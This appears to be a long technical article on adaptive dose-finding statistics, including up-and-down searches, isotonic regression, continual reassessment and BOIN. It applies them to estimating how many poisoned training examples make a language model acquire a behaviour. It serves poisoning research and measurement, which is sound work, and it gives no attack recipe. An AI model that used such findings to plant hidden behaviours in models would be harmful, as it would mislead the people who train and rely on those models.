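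The balance point is 29% for two in a row, 21% for three and 16% for four. Researchers who study hearing and vision often use the reverse rule, which makes the task harder after several correct answers in a row and easier after one mistake. That version balances at 71% correct for two in a row and 79% for three.

A third variant trains *k* models at once at the same dose, then steps up if none is positive and down otherwise. The algebra is the same, so the balance points are too. Other group rules are possible, such as training three models and stepping up if at most one is positive and down if two or three are. This rule balances at the dose where the probability of a positive run is one half.

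The table compares the simple rule with the designs that balance near 29%. The last column gives Oron's figures for how many trials it takes to move 99% of the way from the lowest of ten doses to the long-run average.

| Design | Step up after | Step down after | Positive runs at the balance point | Trials to forget the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | One negative run | One positive run | 50% | 12–34 |
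| Two in a row | Two negative runs in a row | One positive run | 29% | 17–39 |
| Groups of two | A group with no positive run | A group with any positive run | 29% | 20–46 |
| Biased coin | 41% of negative runs | One positive run | 29% | 23–44 |

The two-in-a-row rule is faster than the biased coin, and Oron proves that its doses also cluster more tightly around the balance point. The coin can delay steps by chance. In one of Oron's simulated searches, three steps up took runs of five, six and five negative results, although each negative result had more than a one-in-four chance of triggering a step. Groups of two use slightly more trials than the two-in-a-row rule, but both models in a group train at once, so 20–46 trials take only 10–23 rounds.

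Oron and Hoff (2018), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, simulated these rules in trials of realistic size. With groups of two, 32 patients and six doses, trials most often gave the best dose to five or six of the 15 groups after the first, and the great majority of trials were within two groups of that. A random walk cannot do much better, because it has to change dose after every group unless it is at the lowest or highest dose. In another simulation with 25 patients, the two-in-a-row rule identified the best of seven doses 51% of the time and the best of four 77% of the time, about as often as the model-based designs did.

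The choice of proportion may hardly matter when seeds have similar tipping doses. In Lelle's sweep, these doses differ by about 10%, or 11% including the noise of testing on 60 prompts. If those differences are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the dose at which 29% of runs are positive is about 6% below the dose at which half are, and the 21% dose is about 9% below. A search that locates the balance point only to within 10% would not distinguish these doses. The variants are more useful for behaviours that some seeds acquire at a much lower dose than others.

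### Why averages of turning points are biased

When the search ends, the researcher has to turn a list of doses and results into one estimate. The oldest method is to average the doses, since they hover around the balance point. Many users average only the *turning points*, which are the runs whose result differs from the one before. In the replay these are runs 3 to 6, at 20, 16, 20 and 16 examples, and they give the estimate of 17.9. Averaging all six doses would give 13.1, because the two starting doses lower the average.

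Averaging the doses at turning points became popular after a 1966 simulation study found that it did slightly better than averaging every dose. Oron shows that this method has several faults, including that it does not remove the influence of the starting dose. A search that begins well below the balance point can meet a chance positive result on the way up, so the first turning point tends to be on the same side of the balance point as the starting dose. The second turning point is worse because it lies between the starting dose and the first. Oron suggests that it is more sensible to begin averaging at the third.

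Turning points also over-represent doses far from the balance point. With the simple rule, a search in its long-run state arrives at a dose from below with probability *F*, and the run there is a turning point if it is positive. The search arrives from above with probability 1 − *F*, and then the run is a turning point if it is negative. The chance that a run is a turning point is therefore

*F*² + (1 − *F*)²

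This is one half at the balance point and close to 1 far from it, so stray doses get up to twice the weight they should. That makes the estimate more variable, and also biases it if the seeds' thresholds are spread unevenly around the middle.

For the biased coin and *k* in a row, the average of all doses is biased away from the dose at which half of runs are positive, and averaging only the turning points shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. The two errors sometimes cancel, which may explain why turning points do well in some simulations. In Oron's six simulated settings for two in a row, turning-point averages had a mean squared error between 4% lower and 24% higher than averages of every dose from the first turning point onwards.

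A simulation study that Oron cites found that a reliable estimate needs at least six turning points, but many anaesthetists stop a trial at the fourth, which usually comes after about a dozen patients.

### Fitting a curve that never decreases

Isotonic regression is less sensitive to the starting dose because it uses the results as well as the doses. It finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the observed proportions, weighting each dose by its number of runs. The researcher works up through the doses and, whenever a proportion is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their pooled proportion. If the pooled proportion is out of order with a neighbour, the researcher pools again. Straight lines then connect the points.

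This example comes from one of Oron's simulated searches, with 32 trials and a target proportion of 30%. The doses are on an arbitrary scale.

| Dose | Positive results | Observed proportion | Isotonic regression | Centred isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1 of 8 | 13% | 13% | 13%, at dose 0.17 |
| 0.33 | 4 of 12 | 33% | 30% | 30%, at dose 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 30% | Merged with the row above |
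| 0.67 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100%, at dose 0.67 |

The proportions at 0.33 and 0.50 are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression pools them into 6 positive results out of 20. The fitted curve is then flat at 30% from 0.33 to 0.50. Since 30% is the target proportion, every dose in that interval is an equally good answer.

Centred isotonic regression removes the flat stretch. When two neighbouring proportions come out in the wrong order, chance has probably made the lower dose's proportion too high and the higher dose's too low. Their pooled value is a reasonable estimate for some dose between them, but not for both ends. The method therefore assigns it to a single dose, the average of the two weighted by their numbers of runs:

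(12 × 0.33 + 8 × 0.50) / 20 = 0.40

The estimated 30% dose is now 0.40. But the correction can produce odd results elsewhere. The centred curve climbs from 30% at a dose of 0.40 to 100% at 0.67, so it passes through 56% at 0.50, where only 2 of 8 results were positive. The next dose up has only four results, and they have a large effect on the curve.

The correction usually helps. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, simulated two-in-a-row searches with five doses and 20 to 80 trials, drawing a new random curve for each search. For ordinary S-shaped curves, plain and centred isotonic regression gave different estimates in 23–31% of searches, and in those searches the mean squared error of the plain version was about 1.5 to 1.65 times that of the centred version. The ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.23 when the true curve looked like a staircase, because centring wrongly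 removes real flat stretches. The centred version was clearly worse at estimating the height of a staircase curve at a given dose.

Both methods also work with average responses, which suit training runs better than counts of positive results. Lelle's averages are out of order twice, at 15–16 and 21–22 examples. Pooling gives 31% for the lower pair and 74% for the upper pair, and doesn't change the averages at 18 and 19, so plain and centred isotonic regression both put the tipping dose at 18.4. The probit curve fitted to the same averages put it at 17.9. The estimates differ slightly because the probit curve has an assumed shape, so all ten averages affect where it crosses 50%, while the isotonic estimates depend only on the nearest ones.

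An adaptive search does not change how either curve is fitted. Each dose depends only on earlier results, so the likelihood has the same form as in an experiment with fixed doses. The adaptive choice does affect the estimate's uncertainty, because the number of runs at each dose is random.

### How wide the intervals should be

Oron and Flournoy calculate an interval in two stages. They first find, for each dose, a range of plausible values for the chance of a positive run, using formulas for small counts and the assumption that the curve rises. They then convert this range of heights into a range of doses. Their "local" method divides by the slope of the fitted curve:

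width in dose ≈ width in height / slope

The "global" method treats the upper and lower limits as two curves and finds where each crosses the target proportion. With 20 observations spread evenly over five doses, it gave a finite interval in only about half of the experiments on S-shaped curves, because one limit often never reached the target. The local method gave a finite interval in at least 95% of them.

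The local method can be applied to Lelle's averages (this calculation is not Lelle's). Near 18.4 examples, the standard error of the interpolated response is about 8 percentage points, and the line rises by 10.5 points per example. Dividing the first by the second gives a standard error of about 0.75 examples for the tipping dose, and a 90% interval from roughly 17.2 to 19.7 examples. This treats the slope as known and the runs as independent, but Lelle used the same three seeds at every dose, so the real uncertainty could be greater.

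Confidence intervals from small searches are too narrow. In Oron and Flournoy's simulations of the two-in-a-row rule on S-shaped curves, 90% intervals contained the true dose in 80% of searches with 20 trials, 88% with 40 and about 92% with 80. Correcting for the random number of trials at each dose added only about one percentage point. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by simulating new searches from the fitted curve, does worse. In Oron's tests of the simple rule, its 90% intervals contained the true dose in 70–74% of searches with 15 trials and about 79% with 30.

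Each yes-or-no result reveals little, and no method of analysis can change that. Oron points out that estimating the proportion of positive results at a single dose to within 10 points takes about 100 trials, and warns that statisticians tend to be overconfident about all of these designs. At best, a search can be expected to roughly match an ideal experiment that measures each seed's threshold directly. With thresholds spread by 11%, as in Lelle's sweep, 20 such measurements would locate their median with a standard error of about 3%. Oron's simulated searches came close to that ideal when the thresholds were normally distributed, the steps were small and the search started near the target.

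### Where the design fails

The design does badly when the step is much larger or much smaller than the spread among seeds, and changing the step partway through helps only if done at the right moment. The replay switched to small steps at the first positive run, which worked because the responses at 5 and 10 examples were almost zero. If a behaviour occasionally appears at low doses, one unusual seed could trigger the switch far too early. Climbing from 10 examples to a balance point of 1,000 would then take 21 runs at a ratio of 1.25. Oron found that halving the step at the first turning point improved the estimate in some simulations but was unreliable overall, and that waiting for the third turning point was safer. Another safeguard is to enlarge the step again after three or four moves in the same direction.

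Even with a well-chosen step, starting far from the balance point makes estimates less accurate, because many of the runs then use doses far from it. Averages of the doses are affected most. Isotonic regression is affected less, but it can still be wrong if the search has barely reached the balance point and the curve there is estimated from only two or three runs.

The ends of the ladder can also distort the result. If the balance point is close to the highest possible dose, the search keeps hitting that limit and turning back, so the average dose is too low. Oron advises against setting limits that are not physically necessary. A dose measured as a share of the training data cannot exceed 100%, but a log-odds scale avoids this limit. If a limit is unavoidable, isotonic regression is a better choice than averaging.

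If the response rises and then falls, as with Clarke and colleagues' number lists, the search can settle only at the crossing on the rising side. A search that starts at a dose above the falling-side crossing will usually climb to the top of the ladder and stay there, just as it would if the behaviour never appeared.

Searching for proportions near 0% or 100% in this way takes too many runs. To balance at about 5%, a *k*-in-a-row design needs 13 negative runs in a row before every step up, and to balance at 1% it needs 69. The biased coin needs no fewer runs, since at 5% it allows a step up after only one negative run in 19.

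Sometimes the researcher can avoid the problem by changing the target level instead. The simple rule can find the dose at which a typical model shows the behaviour in 5% of its outputs if the target level is set to 5%. Each model then needs enough test outputs to measure such a low rate. With 300 outputs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

An up-and-down search for the dose at which half of runs change behaviour does not directly give the dose at which one model in twenty goes badly wrong. The only practical way to estimate that second dose is to extrapolate from the first, assuming some distribution of thresholds across seeds. If the thresholds are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 10%, the one-in-twenty dose is about 15% below the half-of-runs dose. But a search of 20 runs would probably include at most one or two models that could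 contradict the assumption.

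## The continual reassessment method and interval designs

An up-and-down search chooses each dose using only the last one or two results. The continual reassessment method uses every result so far to update a dose-response curve, while interval designs use only the proportion of positive runs at the current dose.

### How the method chooses a dose

The researcher first chooses a ladder of doses and a target proportion of positive runs, which will be 50% here. The next step is to guess the chance of a positive run at each dose. These guesses are the *skeleton*, and they must rise with the dose. If φᵤ is the guess for dose *u*, the method assumes that

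chance of a positive run at dose *u* = φᵤ^θ

where θ is a positive number to be estimated from the runs. If θ is 1, the guesses are exactly right. A larger θ lowers the chance at every dose, so the curve crosses 50% at a higher dose, and a smaller θ does the opposite.

Before the first run, the researcher assigns a prior weight to each possible value of θ. After each run, they multiply each weight by the probability of the observed result under that value of θ, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The predicted probability at each dose is the weighted average of the probabilities under the different values of θ, and the next run uses the dose whose predicted probability is closest to the target.

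Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the doses are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples, and that θ is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. The first two runs start together, at 20 and 40 examples. The run at 20 is negative and the run at 40 is positive.

| Examples | Chance if θ = 0.5 | Chance if θ = 1 (the skeleton) | Chance if θ = 2 | Prediction after the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
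| 10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The chance of seeing both results is the chance of a negative run at 20 times the chance of a positive run at 40:

- θ = 0.5: (1 − 0.71) × 0.87 = 0.25
- θ = 1: (1 − 0.50) × 0.75 = 0.38
- θ = 2: (1 − 0.25) × 0.56 = 0.42

Dividing by their total of 1.05 gives weights of 0.24, 0.36 and 0.40. The prediction at 20 examples is then

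0.24 × 0.71 + 0.36 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.45

and the same sum for 40 examples gives 0.70. Since 0.45 is closer to the 50% target, the next run is at 20. If the budget ran out at this point, interpolating between the two predictions on a logarithmic scale would put the half-of-runs dose at about 23 examples.

After a run at 20 examples, the prediction there would be 0.52 if the run was positive and 0.39 if it was negative, compared with 0.66 at 40. The next run would therefore be at 20 in either case.

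The researcher in this example also ruled out two of the five doses before the first run by choosing only three values for θ. The search can never reach 5 or 80 training examples. Even with all the weight on θ = 0.5, the chance at 5 is only 0.22, so the chance at 10 is always closer to the target.

### Setting the skeleton and the prior

The doses do not appear in the formula, so the skeleton alone determines how the method treats them. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) suggests basing the guesses on earlier studies and expert judgement where these exist. Otherwise, the researcher can calibrate the skeleton by choosing one that makes the search perform well over a range of plausible curves. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design* describes a COVID-19 drug trial in which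 the team calibrated the skeleton because they knew little about the drug's safety in those patients.

A skeleton's values should be neither too close together nor too far apart. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives two examples of bad skeletons for trials with a 20% target. With guesses of 12%, 20%, 21%, 22% and 36%, the method can hardly distinguish between the three middle doses. With 1%, 20%, 85%, 90% and 95%, it strongly favours the second dose and does badly if any other dose is the right one.

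Lee and Cheung's calibration method, published in 2009, sets the gaps by formula. The researcher chooses the dose most likely to be right, the number of doses, the target *t* and a margin *δ*. For any two neighbouring doses, some value of θ makes them equally good, with one as far below the target as the other is above it. Lee and Cheung space the guesses so that this distance is always *δ*:

φᵤ^θ = *t* − *δ* and φᵤ₊₁^θ = *t* + *δ*

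Taking logarithms and dividing removes θ:

ln φᵤ₊₁ / ln φᵤ = ln(*t* + *δ*) / ln(*t* − *δ*)

For a 50% target, a margin of 15 percentage points and a best guess of 20 examples, the skeleton is 2%, 18%, 50%, 75% and 89%, which is close to the one in the example. A margin of 5 points gives 29%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 68%, a much shallower curve. With enough runs, the chosen dose should have a proportion of positive runs within the margin *δ* of the target, but another dose on the ladder may be closer.

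The prior for θ needs as much care as the skeleton. Alger, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes*, explain how to make every dose equally likely to be the best one at the start. The researcher finds the values of θ at which the best dose changes, by solving

φᵤ^θ + φᵤ₊₁^θ = 2*t*

for each pair of neighbours. With the example's skeleton, 5 examples is the best dose when θ is below 0.31, 10 when it is between 0.31 and 0.64, 20 up to 1.51, 40 up to 3.83, and 80 above that. A common choice is a bell-shaped prior for ln θ, centred on zero. If its standard deviation is 1.5, each of the five doses starts with a probability between 16% and 23%.

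A very wide prior favours the lowest and highest doses over those in between. With a standard deviation of 10, about 90% of the probability would be on those two doses, because almost every value of θ would be either tiny or huge. The design paper for an arthritis trial, *TRAFIC*, gives the same warning. It chooses the prior's standard deviation so that the position of the best dose on the ladder is as spread out as if all *K* doses were equally likely. The position then has a standard deviation of √((*K*² − 1)/12). For five doses that is 1.41, and the prior with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives almost exactly this spread.

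Simulating the search in advance is the best check on all these choices. Ji (2026) reports in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks drug companies to show how a Bayesian design performs in realistic scenarios, often through simulation. Wheeler and colleagues also recommend listing the doses the method would choose after every possible sequence of the next few results. Such a list would have shown that the search in our example can never test a dose of 5 or 80 training examples. Both checks take seconds of computing, so they are worth running before an expensive set of training runs.

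### What a wrong skeleton does

*Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2016) tested six skeletons on the results of one real cancer trial. All six led to the right dose with 10 to 15 patients. The traditional "3 + 3" design, which treats patients in groups of three and stops once two at a dose have serious side effects, needed 18.

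That result came from a single set of patients, and simulations were less reassuring. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models*, tested the same six skeletons on eight true curves, with 1,000 simulated trials for each combination. On the curve from the earlier trial, the best skeleton led to the right dose in 71.7% of trials, the worst in 34.8%, and 3 + 3 in 64.9%. Averaged over all eight curves, the success rate was between 54% and 64% for the six skeletons and 50% for 3 + 3.

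A less accurate skeleton sometimes found the right dose more often. When the true curve was identical to the "sigmoidal" skeleton, that skeleton found the right dose in 33% of trials, while the "conservative" skeleton did so in 50%. One likely reason is that the skeleton also affects how readily the search moves. Oron and Hoff point out that the estimated crossing point shifts further after each result if the skeleton is shallow than if it is steep.

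For a training experiment, a researcher would naturally base the skeleton on a smaller model, which takes little compute to test at many doses. But Lelle's tipping dose fell from about 18 poisoned examples in the smaller model to about 6 in the larger one. Suppose a researcher used the smaller model's results to centre the example's skeleton on 20 poisoned examples, then applied it to the larger model, where nearly every run at 10 or 20 would be positive. With only three values for θ, the search would need three positive runs at 20 before it moved down to 10, and would then stay there permanently. With the calibrated bell-shaped prior, it would move to 10 after one positive run at 20 and to 5 after one positive run at 10, as an up-and-down search would. A wide enough prior can therefore make up for a skeleton centred on the wrong dose.

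Copying the steepness of the smaller model's curve would be a worse mistake. Lelle's seeds have tipping doses within about 10% of each other, so on this ladder the chance of a positive run would be practically 0% at 5 and 10 examples, about 85% at 20, and practically 100% at 40 and 80. This skeleton has the same fault as the web tool's second example. If the researcher rounds the extreme values to 0 and 1, no result can change them, because 0^θ is always 0 and 1^θ is always 1. It is safer to take only the centre of the skeleton from the smaller model and set the gaps with Lee and Cheung's formula.

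### What to change for training runs

Most cancer trials start at or near the lowest dose and do not skip untested doses. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial with five doses in which the first three patients, at the lowest dose, had no serious side effects. The method recommended the highest dose for the next group, but the doctors chose the middle one. In another trial, the first ten patients took ten increasing doses, from 10 to 3,200 nanograms per kilogram, and none had a serious side effect.

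A researcher training models can drop these limits and start at the dose whose guessed chance is closest to the target, as O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher originally proposed. Limits still make sense if a higher dose means a much longer run.

The limits can also cause strange behaviour. Oron and Hoff describe a trial with 15 doses in which the skeleton and prior pointed to the tenth, but the rules made the doctors start at the first and climb slowly. After 16 patients at the first four doses had no serious side effects, the doctors skipped to the seventh dose, where the next two patients both had serious side effects. The method then recommended going up to the ninth, because its estimate had been far above the doses in use from the beginning and two bad results were not enough to bring it down.

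A second change is to use each model's measured response instead of a yes or no. The formula φᵤ^θ then stands for the average response at a dose, so the search looks for the tipping dose and not the half-of-runs dose. If the responses of single runs scatter normally around that average with standard deviation *σ*, a measured response *y* multiplies the weight of each θ by

exp( −(*y* − φᵤ^θ)² / (2*σ*²) )

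Suppose the negative run at 20 examples had a response of 35%, the positive run at 40 had a response of 70%, and *σ* is 15 percentage points. The weights for θ = 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.03, 0.51 and 0.46. The weight for θ = 0.5 was 0.24 with yes-or-no results, but the measured rates nearly rule it out because it predicts a response of 71% at 20 examples, about twice the measured response. The next run is still at 20 examples, but the researcher knows more about the curve. Near the tipping dose, *σ* should combine the spread between runs with sampling noise, and it should be smaller at the curve's floor and ceiling.

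The third change is to let the slope vary. In the original formula, θ controls both the curve's position and its steepness. With the example's skeleton, lowering the crossing point to about 12 examples (θ = 0.5) also makes the curve so shallow that 22% of runs at 5 examples should be positive. If the true curve is steep and crosses 50% at 12, runs at 5 will all be negative. Ten such results would be about seven times as likely under θ = 1 as under θ = 0.5, so they would push the estimated crossing point up towards 20, away from the true value.

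A curve with two parameters avoids this problem. Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando (2025), in *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*, use

ln( *F*(*d*) / (1 − *F*(*d*)) ) = *β*₀ + exp(*β*₁) ln(*d*/*d*\*)

where *F*(*d*) is the chance of a positive result at dose *d*, and *d*\* is a reference dose near the middle of the ladder. Here *β*₀ sets the height of the curve at the reference dose and *β*₁ sets its steepness. The exponential keeps the slope positive, so the curve always rises. Unlike the original formula, this one uses the actual doses. The statisticians in the 15-dose trial switched to a model of this kind, along with a rule that penalised side effects more heavily, and the recommendation changed from the ninth dose to the sixth.

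The extra parameter does harm if the search keeps its original rule for choosing doses. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* explains that once every patient receives the same dose, the data determine only the curve's height at that dose, which infinitely many pairs of position and slope fit equally well. In O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher's simulations, the one-parameter version did better with up to about 25 patients, even when the two-parameter curve was the true one. The review suggests choosing at random between the doses just above and just below the estimated target, because observations at two doses are enough to estimate two parameters.

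### Interval designs

An interval design chooses the next dose from the proportion of runs so far at the current dose that were positive, without needing a skeleton or a curve. The researcher steps up if this proportion is clearly below the target, steps down if it is clearly above, and otherwise repeats the dose. The best-known version is the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, note that in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration designated BOIN "fit for purpose" for finding doses.

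BOIN defines "clearly" with two reference levels, one that would be too low and one that would be too high. By default they are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target, which gives 30% and 70% for a target of 50%. The design steps up when the results fit a true chance of 30% at least as well as they fit 50%. If *x* is the observed proportion, the two fit equally well when

*x* ln(0.3/0.5) + (1 − *x*) ln(0.7/0.5) = 0

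which gives

*x* = ln(0.7/0.5) / ln( (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.5) ) = 0.397

The same calculation with 70% gives 0.603. The researcher therefore raises the dose when at most 39.7% of runs at the current dose are positive and lowers it when at least 60.3% are, so the whole design fits in a small table.

| Runs so far at this dose | Positive runs for a step up | Positive runs for a repeat | Positive runs for a step down |
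|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0–1 | – | 2–3 |
| 4 | 0–1 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 5 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 0–2 | 3 | 4–6 |

The first time a dose is tested, BOIN makes the same choice as the simple up-and-down rule. The two can differ when the search returns to that dose, because BOIN also counts the earlier runs there. If four runs at 20 examples gave three positive results and a fifth is negative, the up-and-down rule steps up, but BOIN repeats the dose because the overall rate, three out of five or 60%, is within its interval for staying.

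With three runs at a dose, no result leads to repeating that dose. Ji warns that in trials with small groups, results such as one or two out of three can make BOIN move back and forth between doses, and says many trials add rules to limit this. In a training experiment, this movement does little harm because it provides runs on both sides of the target.

BOIN's safety rule is less suitable. Once there is more than a 95% probability that a dose's true rate exceeds the target, the rule permanently removes that dose and every dose above it. For a 50% target, four positive runs out of four are enough to trigger removal. Removing doses protects patients, but in a training experiment it makes an unlucky streak impossible to correct, as plain binary search does.

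A more general version, gBOIN, compares the average of a continuous measurement with two boundaries, so it can use measured responses directly. If the responses are normally distributed with the same spread at each dose, the boundaries are halfway between the target and each reference level, at 40% and 60% in this example. On Lelle's averages, a search would step up from 16 poisoned examples (31%), step down from 20 (73%), and stay at 18 (46%) or 19 (56%). *An adaptive gBOIN design with shrinkage boundaries for phase I dose-finding trials* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) develops a variant for a children's cancer trial with a continuous outcome, which is a precedent for using the measured rate.

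At the end of a trial, BOIN usually estimates the rate at each dose by isotonic regression. Wakayama and colleagues kept BOIN's rule for choosing doses but fitted their two-parameter curve at the end instead. In simulations with 36 patients and six doses, this increased the proportion of trials that found the right dose by about 6 percentage points on average. Across the eight scenarios, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.

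### Oron and Hoff's challenge

Advocates of the continual reassessment method usually compare it with 3 + 3, which performs worse than almost every other design. In the simulations already mentioned, Oron and Hoff compared the continual reassessment method with an up-and-down design and with an interval design that Ivanova, Flournoy and Chung published in 2007. Each simulated trial had six doses and 32 patients, treated in pairs. The target was a 30% chance of serious side effects, and the interval design repeated a dose when the observed rate at that dose was between 20% and 40%. Oron and Hoff simulated 1,000 samples of patients in each of six scenarios, one for each possible position of the right dose. They tested all three designs on the same patients in the same order.

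| Position of the right dose | Continual reassessment | Interval design | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| 2 | 47% | 53% | 51% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% | 63% |
| 4 | 59% | 46% | 48% |
| 5 | 47% | 43% | 45% |
| 6 (highest) | 29% | 49% | 55% |

The figures are the proportion of trials that ended with the right dose. They average 52%, 54% and 54% over the six scenarios, so the model gave no overall advantage. The averages after 16 patients were also within two percentage points of each other. The continual reassessment method did worst when the highest dose was right, partly because its prior gave that dose only a 5% chance. Raising that chance to 15% increased the success rate from 29% to 41%, and lowering it to 0.2% reduced the rate to 7%.

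The designs differed much more in how they distributed patients. When the third dose was right, the continual reassessment method gave that dose to an average of about 8.5 of the 15 pairs after the first, well above what an up-and-down design can achieve. But in 14% of trials it gave the right dose to two pairs or fewer, which is less than an equal division among the six doses would have provided. When the right dose was the second, which was also the starting dose, the most common number of later pairs at that dose was zero. In about a fifth of trials, the method moved away from the right dose after the first pair and never returned.

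To find the cause, Oron and Hoff took one set of 32 patients per scenario and shuffled their order 1,000 times. The number of pairs at the right dose varied almost as much as before, so the main cause was the order in which patients arrived, not which patients were in the trial.

Early results have so much influence because the method always chooses the dose that currently looks best. After a handful of results, one more usually changes the estimate too little to change the choice, so the trial stays at one dose and produces no new data on the others. In all six scenarios, about half of the trials had used the same dose five times in a row by the eighth pair, and 80–90% had done so by the twelfth. Trials that settled early were no more likely to have settled on the right dose, and may have been less likely. The interval design showed the same sensitivity to the order of results, so the curve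 and the prior are not the cause.

### What defenders say, and what matters for training

*Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010) argues for the method mainly on the ethical ground that each patient should receive the dose that currently seems best for them. On this view, the design is meant to concentrate patients at one dose. The 2010 paper predates this version of Oron and Hoff's paper and does not respond to it directly.

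The review also argues that the method is efficient. In large samples, it estimates the chance of side effects at the recommended dose as precisely as if every patient had received that dose. In simulations of small trials, it found the right dose almost as often as an ideal design that uses each patient's exact threshold, which leaves little room for improvement. This is compatible with Oron and Hoff's results if all the designs they compared perform nearly as well as the ideal design.

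In one of the review's examples, a simulated trial had 16 patients and a target rate of 20% for serious side effects. The first nine patients received increasing doses, up to the third of six, where two out of three had serious side effects. The method then gave the remaining seven patients the second dose. This was the right choice, since the true rate at that dose was 22%. But the 90% confidence interval for that rate was 7% to 39%, so settling on that dose was not strong evidence that it was the right one.

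Wheeler and colleagues' advice on stopping partly addresses this concern. They accept that a trial may stop after many patients in a row receive the same dose, but say that the number should be justified by a probability, such as at least 90% certainty that the dose is right after ten in a row. They also recommend adjusting the prior until simulations give good results. Oron and Hoff's figures suggest that this adjustment helps most when the original prior is badly lopsided. In another of their simulations, with four doses, correcting an uneven skeleton and prior increased the success rate by only 2 percentage points.

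The ethical argument does not apply to training runs, and there is no benefit in giving more of them the right dose. Oron and Hoff's complaint about trials with few patients at the right dose therefore matters less here than in medicine. If the researcher fits a curve to the results, a run slightly above or below the tipping dose can be just as useful as one exactly at it.

The argument about efficiency applies only partly, because it concerns the chance of a positive result at a chosen dose, while the researcher wants to know the dose at which that chance is 50%. Suppose 12 of 20 runs at 20 examples are positive. If seeds' thresholds have a spread of 11%, as in Lelle's sweep, the 50% dose is probably about 3% lower than 20 examples. If the spread is a factor of two, it is about 16% lower. Twenty runs at a single dose cannot distinguish these cases, but ten runs at each of two doses might.

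Oron and Hoff's other concerns apply fully to training. The order of random seeds is arbitrary, so the answer should not depend heavily on which seeds came first. A researcher who sees the same dose chosen five times in a row could also easily stop too soon. Oron and Hoff mainly recommend estimating the target dose on a continuous scale instead of selecting one from a fixed list. Clinical trials have practical reasons to select from a list, such as the sizes of available tablets, but a dataset can contain 17 or 18 poisoned examples as easily as 16 or 20.

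For a researcher who only wants an estimate, the better default is therefore to choose doses with an up-and-down or interval rule, then fit a two-parameter curve to the measured responses. The simulations supporting this all used yes-or-no results and mostly aimed for a 30% rate, so the ranking of methods could change for measured responses and a 50% target. The continual reassessment method is most attractive when the researcher has good prior information but only perhaps five or six runs, too few for a simple rule to work up through the doses. Even then, it makes sense to place the last one or two runs on either side of the estimate to show how steep the curve is.

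## Designs that choose the most informative next run

The continual reassessment method gives the next run the dose whose predicted chance of a positive result is closest to the target. Training runs have no patients to protect, so a researcher can instead calculate how much they would learn from each possible run and choose the most informative one.

### Expected information gain

The example from the previous section shows how this works. It had five doses and three possible curves (θ = 0.5, 1 and 2), whose weights after two runs were 0.24, 0.36 and 0.40. Entropy measures how uncertain the researcher still is about which curve is right:

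entropy = −Σ *w* log₂ *w*

where the *w* are the weights. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The entropy here is 1.55 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three possibilities.

Suppose the next run is at 10 examples. Under the three curves, the chance of a positive result is 45%, 20% and 4%, or 20% on average using the current weights. A positive result would change the weights to 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08 and reduce the entropy to 1.30 bits. A negative result would change them to 0.17, 0.35 and 0.48 and reduce the entropy only to 1.47 bits. The average of these two entropies, weighted by the chance of each result, is 1.44 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.12 bits. The same calculation for the other doses gives this table.

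| Examples | Predicted chance of a positive run | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 45% | 0.10 |
| 40 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.02 |

The continual reassessment method would choose 20 examples, but a run at 10 would be slightly more informative. The result at 20 is harder to predict, but most of that uncertainty is due to chance and would remain even if the researcher knew the right curve. The result at 10 depends more on which curve is right, and a positive run there would nearly rule out θ = 2.

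The calculation also works for measured rates. Suppose the three curves describe the average response, and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With the same starting weights, a run at 20 examples would provide about 0.64 bits, and 20 becomes the best dose. If the researcher recorded only whether the response passed 50%, the same run would provide about 0.41 bits.

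### The best doses on a known curve

Statisticians have worked out the most informative doses exactly for some curves. The standard criterion, D-optimality, minimizes the joint uncertainty about a curve's position and slope. For yes-or-no results on a logistic curve, *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) puts half the runs at each of two doses, equally far above and below the middle of the curve. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes these doses as the two shoulders of the curve.

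The exact doses come from a trade-off. Let *c* be the distance of each dose from the middle in log-odds, and *p* the chance of a positive result at the upper dose. The design is best when

*c* × *p*(1 − *p*)

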